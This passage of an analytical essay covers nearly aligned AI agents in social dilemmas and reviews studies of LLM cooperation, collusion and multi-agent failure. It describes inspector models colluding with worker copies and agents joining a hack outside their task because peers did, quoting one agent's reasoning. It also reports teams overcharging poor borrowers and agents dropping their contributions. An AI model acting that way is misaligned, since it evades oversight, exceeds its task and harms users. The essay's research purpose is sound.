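Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general definition in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* A similarity equilibrium is a strategy shared by all players that none wants to leave when each expects the others to copy its change with given probabilities. If the probability of copying, b, is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players are exact copies and choose whatever is best for all of them. The researchers find every similarity equilibrium of a traveller's dilemma with a reward of 2. With claims from 2 to 9, this is the published service game, and the result is as follows.

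| Probability that the partner copies a change | Similarity equilibria |
|---|---|
| up to 2/9 | (0,0) |
| between 2/9 and 1/2 | none |
| exactly 1/2 | (5,5), (6,6), (7,7) |
| above 1/2, up to 2/3 | (6,6), (7,7) |
| above 2/3 | (7,7) |

In the second row, the agents have no stable pair of levels. With b at 30%, for example, an agent at (0,0) expects 2.7 if it jumps to 7 and 2 if it stays. But at any tie above 0, an agent gains 0.4 by dropping one level.

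Unlike the other arrangements, high similarity also removes the bad equilibrium, at least for agents that reason in this way. On a fine scale, though, the agents have to be almost identical. The next table gives the minimum each arrangement needs to keep both agents at the top, with a bonus of 4 in every case.

| Quality levels | Chance of another round | Payment by an agent that undercuts | Chance that the partner copies a change |
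|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 in steps of 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 50% |
| 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 | 21% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01 | 22% | 1.99 | 99.5% |
| 0 to 400 in steps of 1 | 0.25% | 1 | 50% |

A longer quality range makes good quality much easier to sustain through repetition, but not through similarity. An agent that fears future punishment could lose the whole range of quality, while an agent that expects its partner to copy it considers only its next step. When that step is small, similarity has to offset nearly all of the bonus's attraction.

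### Whether an agent should count on being copied

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each option by the outcome it expects given that it takes that option. Two exact copies will choose the same level, so an agent that follows this theory compares only the entries in the table where both levels match, and picks (7,7).

Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only the effects of its choice, and choosing 7 does not raise the partner's level. If the partner has chosen any level above 0, the agent gets a higher payoff by choosing one level lower. A causal agent that knows its partner is a copy also knows that the partner has worked this out, so 0 is the only conclusion both can consistently hold.

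The usual argument for the evidential view is that copies who follow it get 9 each, while causal copies get 2. A defender of the causal view can reply that the causal agents faced worse partners. An agent whose partner chooses 0 can't do better than choose 0 itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the dispute to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 work and regard it as unsettled. Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle it. They offer their definition mainly to describe how language models behave, and accept that a strict causal reasoner would reject it.

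The dispute matters less to a designer who deploys both agents. The designer causes both choices by choosing the agents' shared code, so even a causal theorist would want to write code that picks 7 against a copy. This argument fails when the agents have different owners, because an owner who can secretly change one program to choose 6 gets 10 instead of 9. The owners then face the same problem the agents did.

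It is also unclear whether training produces causal or evidential reasoners. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite evidence that one common form of Q-learning behaves more like a causal reasoner and that some other methods lead to evidential behavior. For language models, Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to hold views more favorable to evidential reasoning.

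### Language models under four arrangements

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. They ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a game about trusting a partner with an investment, and a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, in prompts that didn't name the games.

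In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and models saw the last three rounds. In the games with mediators and contracts, each model first proposed a rule. The models then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one if they accepted it. Every combination of models played three times.

Without any arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game. The next table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. In the traveller's dilemma, this share is equivalent to average service quality, because the two agents' payoffs always add up to twice the service quality plus the bonus. The last column gives that quality on the scale from 0 to 3.

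| Arrangement | Gain achieved, all four games | Gain achieved, traveller's dilemma | Average quality, traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 6% | 0.2 |
| Reputation, longer records | 23% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Reputation, simple records | 32% | 4% | 0.1 |
| Repetition | 59% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Mediator | 70% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Contract | 80% | 71% | 2.1 |

The averages across all four games overstate what to expect in the service game, especially from repetition and reputation. Reputation recovered up to a third of the gain overall but had no visible benefit in the traveller's dilemma, where quality was slightly lower than with no arrangement.

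With levels from 0 to 3 and a bonus of 4, permanent punishment sustains the top level if the chance of another round is at least 25%. The models had an 80% chance, so impatience can't explain the weak results for repetition. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen frequently made low claims in the first round, before their partner had done anything. Gemini did best under repetition, with an average payoff of about 3.5, compared with 2.4 for GPT-4o.

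Under reputation, the models did not seem to use the records as intended. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. Longer records, which in theory are needed to distinguish punishment from defection, made results worse across the four games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well. If so, the problem could fade as models improve, but for now reputation looks like a poor choice for sustaining quality.

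Mediators and contracts need only one good proposal and enough agents willing to accept it. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the mediators that models proposed was an equilibrium in 80% to 89% of cases. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public-goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning proposal was sound. This failure explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts.

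Contracts spread the gains unevenly. In the traveller's dilemma, Gemini without reasoning averaged 5.3 points, while GPT-4o averaged 2.3. Each player gets 5 if both make the top claim, but a model can exceed that by collecting payments or by undercutting a partner that makes the top claim. Users of a joint service might not mind the uneven split, but the owner of the weaker agent would.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without repetition, mediators or contracts, this switching removed what little cooperation there was. With any of these arrangements, average quality in the traveller's dilemma rose to the maximum of 3. Models that cooperate with each other then earn the most, so competition between models helps users instead of hurting them. The simulation only switches users between fixed models, though,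 and doesn't train any model to exploit the others.

The models' written reasoning also suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. When another model classified their explanations, the most common considerations were their own payoffs and equilibrium play. This is encouraging for a designer because it means these arrangements don't depend on the agents being kind.

The test provides less evidence about nearly aligned agents. The bonus in its traveller's dilemma is 133% of the range, the same ratio as in the Virginia students' game with an 80-cent reward, where claims ended at 1% of the range. The models' poor results without help are therefore unsurprising. They might do better with a small bonus, as people do, but these results can't show whether they would.

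The short range also affects one of the paper's theoretical remarks. Tewolde and colleagues list letting one player commit first among the arrangements that can't resolve social dilemmas. In their version of the traveller's dilemma, the first mover gains nothing by starting at the top of the range. With levels from 0 to 7 it does gain, so letting players choose in turn works.

### Language models and similarity scores

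Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly they and their partner make decisions. Most of the tests used a prisoner's dilemma in which, according to the formula, cooperation becomes the better choice at 50%. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine defected every time at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. When the experimenters raised the benefit of cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%, the models that followed the scores also switched at lower scores. Their written reasoning often contained much the same calculation as the formula.

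Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, usually because it treated its partner as an independent decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score.

Five of the models also played the traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5. The theory predicts the lowest claim for similarity scores up to 40% and permits the highest from 50%. Gemini and DeepSeek followed roughly the same pattern as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that DeepSeek mostly made low claims at 100%, where the case for a high claim is strongest. Gemma made the top claim only at 100%, and then only about 60% of the time. Claude's claims were scattered. GPT-5.4 mini did not respond to the score but made the lowest claim only 50% to 70% of the time, apparently because it was trying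 to stay just below its partner. These results rest on ten samples for each model and score, and they suggest that similarity is a rather unreliable way to keep quality up when there are more than two quality levels.

A more serious weakness is that some models act on meaningless scores. Kundu and colleagues told five models which test the score came from. The tests included moral dilemmas, exam questions, personality questionnaires, and random die rolls and coin tosses that had nothing to do with either model. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the score came from dice or coins. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these random scores, but when the score reached 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared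 their birthday.

The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Three of the nine models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues then computed real similarity scores from the models' answers on four tests and had the models play using those scores. With scores from difficult exam questions, where the models often disagreed, they recovered only about 2% of the possible gain, compared with 71% to 73% with scores from moral dilemmas and personality questions. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers or explanations, they recovered 40% to 80%. They tended to rate each other as very similar, even on the exam questions, where their answers differed most.

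The paper ranks the better versions alongside contracts and mediators, but it compares its results from the prisoner's dilemma with Tewolde and colleagues' averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition recovered 77% of the gain, mediators 83% and contracts 84%. Against those figures, the scores from moral dilemmas and personality questions do worse than all three, and only the best version based on the models' own judgments, at 80%, beats repetition. Even this ranking is rough, because the two studies used different models.

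A meaningless score would do limited harm in a single round of the service game. If agent 1 trusts the score and chooses 7, and agent 2 ignores it and chooses 6, the users still get a quality of 6. The danger is greater where a trusting agent has more to lose, because anyone who can supply a false score can exploit that agent.

### Cooperation against outsiders

In the service game, users benefit whenever the agents cooperate, but this isn't true of every game with the same payoffs. In Basu's story, a contract, a mediator or a pair of programs that read each other's code would help the two travellers at the airline's expense.

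Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of firms that use AI programs to set prices, whose customers need those programs to compete. They add that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems. If one agent checks another's work, for instance, its owner doesn't want the two to agree to let mistakes pass. Tewolde et al. and Kundu et al. both warn that their results could help agents collude. Kundu et al. add that if many agents behave alike, they may also all fail at once.

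Contracts and mediators are easier for a designer to control than repetition and similarity, because somebody has to run them and can refuse to enforce an agreement that harms outsiders. Repetition and similarity often arise without planning, because the same few models meet repeatedly in many different tasks. If a company uses copies of one model both to do the work and to inspect it, the inspector may therefore cooperate with the worker instead of checking the work.

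## What the example shows about aligning AI agents

Conitzer and Oesterheld offer the service game as a reply to people who believe that carefully aligning each agent is enough, and that game theory will therefore matter little. If those people were right, nobody would need contracts, mediators or similarity scores.

### From one decision-maker to two

Close alignment guarantees a good result when a single agent makes every decision. Suppose one program set both quality levels and received agent 1's payoff. It could always choose (7,7) for a payoff of at least 7, so it would never choose anything with a lower payoff. Its payoff exceeds service quality by at most ε, so the service quality must be at least Q − ε. In the published table, users would lose only one level of quality.

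With two decision-makers there is no such guarantee. For any positive share of the quality range, however small, there is a version of the game in which neither agent's payoff ever differs from service quality by more than that share, yet the only equilibrium gives the lowest quality. So no degree of alignment short of perfection is enough by itself to rule out the lowest quality.

This is a claim about what can happen, and people easily mistake it for a claim about what will happen. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that success in aligning individual systems doesn't guarantee success for the groups they form, and the service game supports this. The paper also concludes that harm arising from interactions is likely to become a major risk. One example can't support that conclusion, because the risk depends on how often agents find themselves in games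 like this one.

The worst result occurs only when the bonus exceeds two quality steps, good work by one agent does almost nothing to offset poor work by the other, and the agents cannot respond to each other's choices. Each of these conditions is easy to imagine in a real system, but the combination may be rare. When the bonus is small compared with the range, replacing the minimum with the average prevents most of the loss.

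Some groups of imperfect agents may be better than their members. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers developers who all try to build an aligned model and miss in random directions. With enough models, the errors nearly cancel, and the average of the models' utilities is close to the user's. In the service game, the errors cancel exactly. The average of the two payoffs is q + 2 in every cell, so it ranks the outcomes as the users do. But neither agent acts on the average. Someone could therefore use this cancellation by collecting the agents' opinions about which outcome is best, but not by letting each agent set its own level.

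### Close payoffs and different choices

A critic could object that these agents were never nearly aligned in the sense that matters, because at every tie above the lowest, each agent wants to reduce quality and the users don't.

The objection is partly right, and how far depends on which outcomes one compares. In the published table, the users prefer one cell to the other in 1,708 pairs, and Agent 1 has the opposite preference in 306 of them, or 18%. If levels go up to 400 and the bonus stays the same, the share is about 0.5%. An auditor who then asked the agent to compare random pairs of outcomes would find it almost perfectly aligned.

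The agent, though, chooses between its own levels while its partner's stays fixed, not between random outcomes. When the partner is at level c, any level from c up is best for the users, but c − 1 is best for the agent. They disagree about the best choice at every partner level except 0, however many levels there are.

The agents are close to the users in their payoffs and in most of their rankings, but not in their choices, which is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "almost perfectly aligned". The example is still worrying because each wrong choice is only one step away from a right one. If a tester pairs one of these agents with a partner that always supplies 7, the agent supplies 6. With levels up to 400, it supplies 399, and the users lose a quarter of one percent. Most testers would pass both agents, but the two would deliver 0 together.

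A tester could catch the problem with a stricter test, by setting the partner's contribution at several levels in turn and checking whether the agent ever goes below it. But the tester would need to know in advance to look for this.

### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives a more systematic way to locate the failure. It separates whether each agent serves its own principal (control) from whether the agents do well together (cooperation). Either can fail because of what the agents want (alignment) or how well they pursue it (capability).

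To measure the alignment of an agent with its principal, the paper shifts and rescales both sets of payoffs so that they are comparable, then takes the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. If every outcome has equal weight, as in the paper's experiments, the score is

1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs. Unrelated preferences score about 0.29. If the users are the principal and q is their payoff, the agents in the published table score 0.62, which few people would call nearly aligned. With levels up to 400, they score 0.99.

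On the other reading, each agent serves its own group of people perfectly, so control is complete. Each agent is also fully capable, because capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply, and these agents always play theirs. Their preferences are close to each other's when the range is long. The only thing left that can fail is collective capability, which measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents close. The paper uses a traveller's dilemma with a growing number of choices to prove that a failure of collective capability alone can make the principals lose almost everything.

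The paper's main bound on the principals' loss becomes very simple here. Write C for collective capability. With perfect control, the loss is at most

(1 − C) × (9 − 2) = 7(1 − C),

where 9 and 2 are each agent's payoffs at (7,7) and (0,0). Service quality is therefore at least 7C on average. If the agents can do no better than the equilibrium, C is 0 and the bound allows the full loss of 7, which is what happens.

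A second bound, based on how similar the agents' preferences are, limits the difference between the payoff each agent would most like, 10, and the payoff both can have together, 9. Near alignment therefore keeps this one-point gap small, but not the seven-point gap between the best joint outcome and the equilibrium. With levels up to 400, the first gap is still 1, while the second is 400.

These bounds describe the worst case. The paper also reports results for randomly generated delegation games, with 25 games at each setting and about ten outcomes per game. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. This is some evidence that the service game is atypical, since random payoffs will rarely form a long sequence of undercuts.

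The result supports little more than this, however, because the experimenters fixed how well the agents cooperated before measuring it. In the runs that varied alignment, collective capability was set at 0.9, so the agents had already overcome most of the failure to cooperate that traps them in the service game. The payoffs were also drawn at random, which is not how people design jobs for AI agents.

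### When closeness does limit the damage

Other researchers have studied when a small change to a game has only a small effect on how people play it. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, begin with potential games, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing its own choice alone. The service game without its bonus is a potential game, with q as the function. In such games, players who keep improving their own payoffs eventually settle at an equilibrium.

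Candogan and colleagues measure the distance between two games by the largest difference in what a player gains by changing their choice. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves those gains the same, so the distance between the old game and the new one is zero. This measure addresses part of the critic's complaint, because it compares incentives instead of payoffs, and the agents still count as nearly aligned. The bonus adds at most 4 to what an agent gains by changing its level, so the distance from the game without a bonus is 4, however long the range of levels.

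Their guarantees weaken as the number of outcomes grows. If players keep moving to better replies, they end up where no player can gain more by switching than the distance times the number of outcomes. For the published table, that limit is 4 × 64 = 256 points, though no payoff in the game exceeds 10. Even a tight bound would guarantee only stability, and (0,0) is already fully stable.

Another of their results does concern quality. Suppose agents take turns to revise their choices and usually pick the best reply, but sometimes experiment. As the experiments become rarer, the agents spend nearly all their time at outcomes whose quality falls short of the maximum by no more than

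4 × distance × (number of outcomes − 1).

If each agent can choose only 0 or 7, there are four outcomes and the limit is 12ε, so a bonus below about 0.58 guarantees the top quality. With all eight levels, the limit is 252ε, and the same guarantee requires a bonus below 0.004. Closeness limits the damage in games with few outcomes, or where the bonus is tiny compared with a single step. The service game meets neither condition, because it has many outcomes and a bonus larger than two steps.

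The bounds are far from exact, since ties in the published game already hold when the bonus is 2. They weaken because the movers' gains can add up to more than zero even when the agents end up back where they started. Suppose agent 1 is at 0 and agent 2 is at 1. Agent 2 moves up to 7, and agent 1 follows to 6. Neither move changes who gets the bonus. The agents then undercut each other six times, which returns them to 0 and 1. Each undercut wins the whole bonus, so the movers' gains total 24 points over the eight moves. In a potential game, the gains around any loop add up to zero. The service game must therefore differ from every potential game by at least 24/8 = 3 points on some move.

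A weakest-link game is exactly that close to the service game. Each agent receives q minus half a point for every level of its own effort, and every outcome in which all agents choose the same level is an equilibrium. So the closest game to the service game in which agents can safely settle at the top level is one where the benefit of saving effort is proportional to the effort saved.

### Where a fixed bonus might come from

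This bears on a second objection, that a fixed-size bonus is artificial. An agent that spends a little less time on its work usually saves only a little time.

The objection is strong when agents are tempted only to save effort, but weaker when someone compares them and rewards one, because comparisons tend to produce a winner.

| Source of the temptation | Fixed prize | Saving in proportion |
|---|---|---|
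| Credit | An operator rewards whichever agent used less computing time | An operator pays for each second saved |
| Routing of work | The next job goes to whichever agent finished sooner | Each agent's share of jobs grows with its lead |
| Compute budgets | A fixed extra allowance goes to the lighter user | Each agent keeps what it doesn't use |
| Principals with different interests | A ministry gives a grant to the hospital that spent less | Each hospital keeps its own savings |

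All four assume that careful work takes longer or costs more, so the cheaper or faster agent has usually supplied lower quality. The third column leads to a weakest-link game and the second to the service game, if the comparison is accurate enough to detect small differences. Operators choose between these options all the time, probably without seeing this as a safety decision. Where they have a choice, rewarding agents for the amount they save seems much safer than rewarding them for coming first.

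Agents that share a compute budget can also overuse it to do their own tasks better, unlike agents in the service game, which lower their own quality to beat a partner. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents compete for limited computing power. Each agent asks for too much, which makes the whole system less efficient. Telling the agents to put the system's rules first, or to weigh those rules together with their own tasks, improved efficiency but did not eliminate the problem.

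### Agents that talk, meet again and have supervisors

Real agents seldom choose just once, without communicating or being observed. Repetition is the strongest part of this third objection, because when the range of possible quality is long, agents need only a tiny chance of meeting again to sustain the highest level. Anyone who cites the example as a warning about nearly aligned agents should also acknowledge that these agents are the easiest to keep at high quality through repetition.

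Repeating the game helps only if the agents use the opportunity to cooperate. With repetition, the language models in *CoopEval* achieved only about a third of the available gain in their traveller's dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that some games happen only once, with nuclear war as the extreme case.

Communication between agents helps less than one might expect unless promises are binding, because an agent that believes its partner's promise to supply 7 gains by breaking its own promise. Communication can also spread bad conduct. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Knowing what others are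 doing is supposed to help groups cooperate, but this agent used that knowledge as an excuse to continue.

Supervision has to be fast as well as accurate. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. Those programs interacted repeatedly in a regulated market. The crash therefore makes repeated interaction and oversight less reassuring as general safeguards, although it wasn't caused by programs undercutting one another with lower quality.

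These replies leave a narrower worry about agents that meet strangers, do work that nobody can easily check, and earn rewards that depend on beating a partner. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect people to deploy more and more assistants that act on their behalf, and warn that competent assistants can then produce poor results for everyone. Their warning covers many social dilemmas besides this one.

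### Teams that do worse than their members

The most direct evidence outside stylised games that good agents can form a worse group comes from Anthropic. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single language models with teams built from the same model. They wrote business proposals in ten tasks and software in two. In every task, the most profitable solution conflicted with ethical behaviour. For example, one client wanted a bank to earn more from consumer loans, and the easiest way was to overcharge poor borrowers.

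Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers judged mainly by the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. On the loan task, a single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Single agents refused more often, but that explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the business proposals. People who rated a sample of proposals without knowing their origin also found the gap.

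Shen and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. Agents with a narrow task, such as a financial projection, overlooked the ethical problem in the overall task, and agents that ignored ethics stopped writing to colleagues that objected or refused. This differs from undercutting, because no agent in these teams gained anything by being less ethical than a colleague, and from free-riding, because the agents worked hard.

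The second cause partly resembles the minimum rule, because if a team can work around its most scrupulous members, its conduct will depend largely on the least scrupulous. But it needs a different remedy from the service game, since changing a bonus does nothing for a team that has no bonus. Someone has to monitor the whole task and have the power to stop it.

The result also varies a lot between models. Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's alignment blog that the gaps were much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The single agents were also imperfect. When the task was to sell more painkillers, they averaged 5.16 on an ethics scale from 1 to 7, while the teams averaged 3.42. The study is good evidence that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what would happen to almost perfectly aligned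 agents.

### Partners that stop contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from training that looks more like the service game. Pairs of agents work in turns to solve mathematics problems, with one planning and the other carrying out the steps. Both run on the same model and are rewarded based on the final answer, so they seem to have a purely common interest.

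During training, the second agent nearly stopped contributing, leaving steps blank or copying what the planner had written. Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. The second agent's influence fell towards zero while the planner's grew. On one set of problems, the pair's score fell from 75.0 to 74.4 after training. Across seven sets, the trained pair averaged 52.0 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.1 for an agent trained alone.

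Part of the cause was that the training formula divides the learning signal for each turn by the number of turns. A correct solution in two turns therefore reinforces each turn twice as strongly as a correct solution in four. This favours short exchanges, and an agent can keep them short by writing nothing. Zhang and colleagues claim that wrong answers produce the same bias, but by their own formula wrong answers should favour longer exchanges, because each turn of a short wrong solution gets a stronger penalty.

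Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also rewarded steps that influenced later ones, and rewarded the second agent for discarding its earlier work when that made a correct answer more likely. With all three changes, the average rose to 58.4.

This was closer to two agents sharing one wrong objective than to free-riding, because the preference for short exchanges applied to the pair as a whole. People would call the same behavior free-riding in a human team, but the agent saved nothing for itself and gained nothing by contributing less than the planner. The incentive's origin is relevant to anyone who thinks the bonus in the service game is far-fetched. The designers had added the division to correct another bias, and it gave the agents an incentive that appears nowhere in the stated reward.

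Other studies find groups going wrong because their members defer to one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that gave acceptable answers when alone adopted the opposite position under pressure from a majority. A few stubborn agents could push the group past a tipping point, and the group stayed there after they left. This resembles the weakest-link game, which has many stable outcomes, more than a game whose only stable outcome is bad. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests for a machine equivalent of social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in larger groups. It measures how a model's reasoning changes when it expects to be part of a group. No messages pass between agents, so the model has no partner to undercut.

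None of these experiments paid an agent for contributing less than its partner. To look for undercutting in a working team, researchers could give two agents a joint task with a graded result and add a small prize for whichever agent uses less computing time. They could then replace the prize with a payment for each second saved, keeping the total payout about the same. If quality fell much further under the prize, the agents would be responding to the comparison with their partner rather than to the computing time the work takes.
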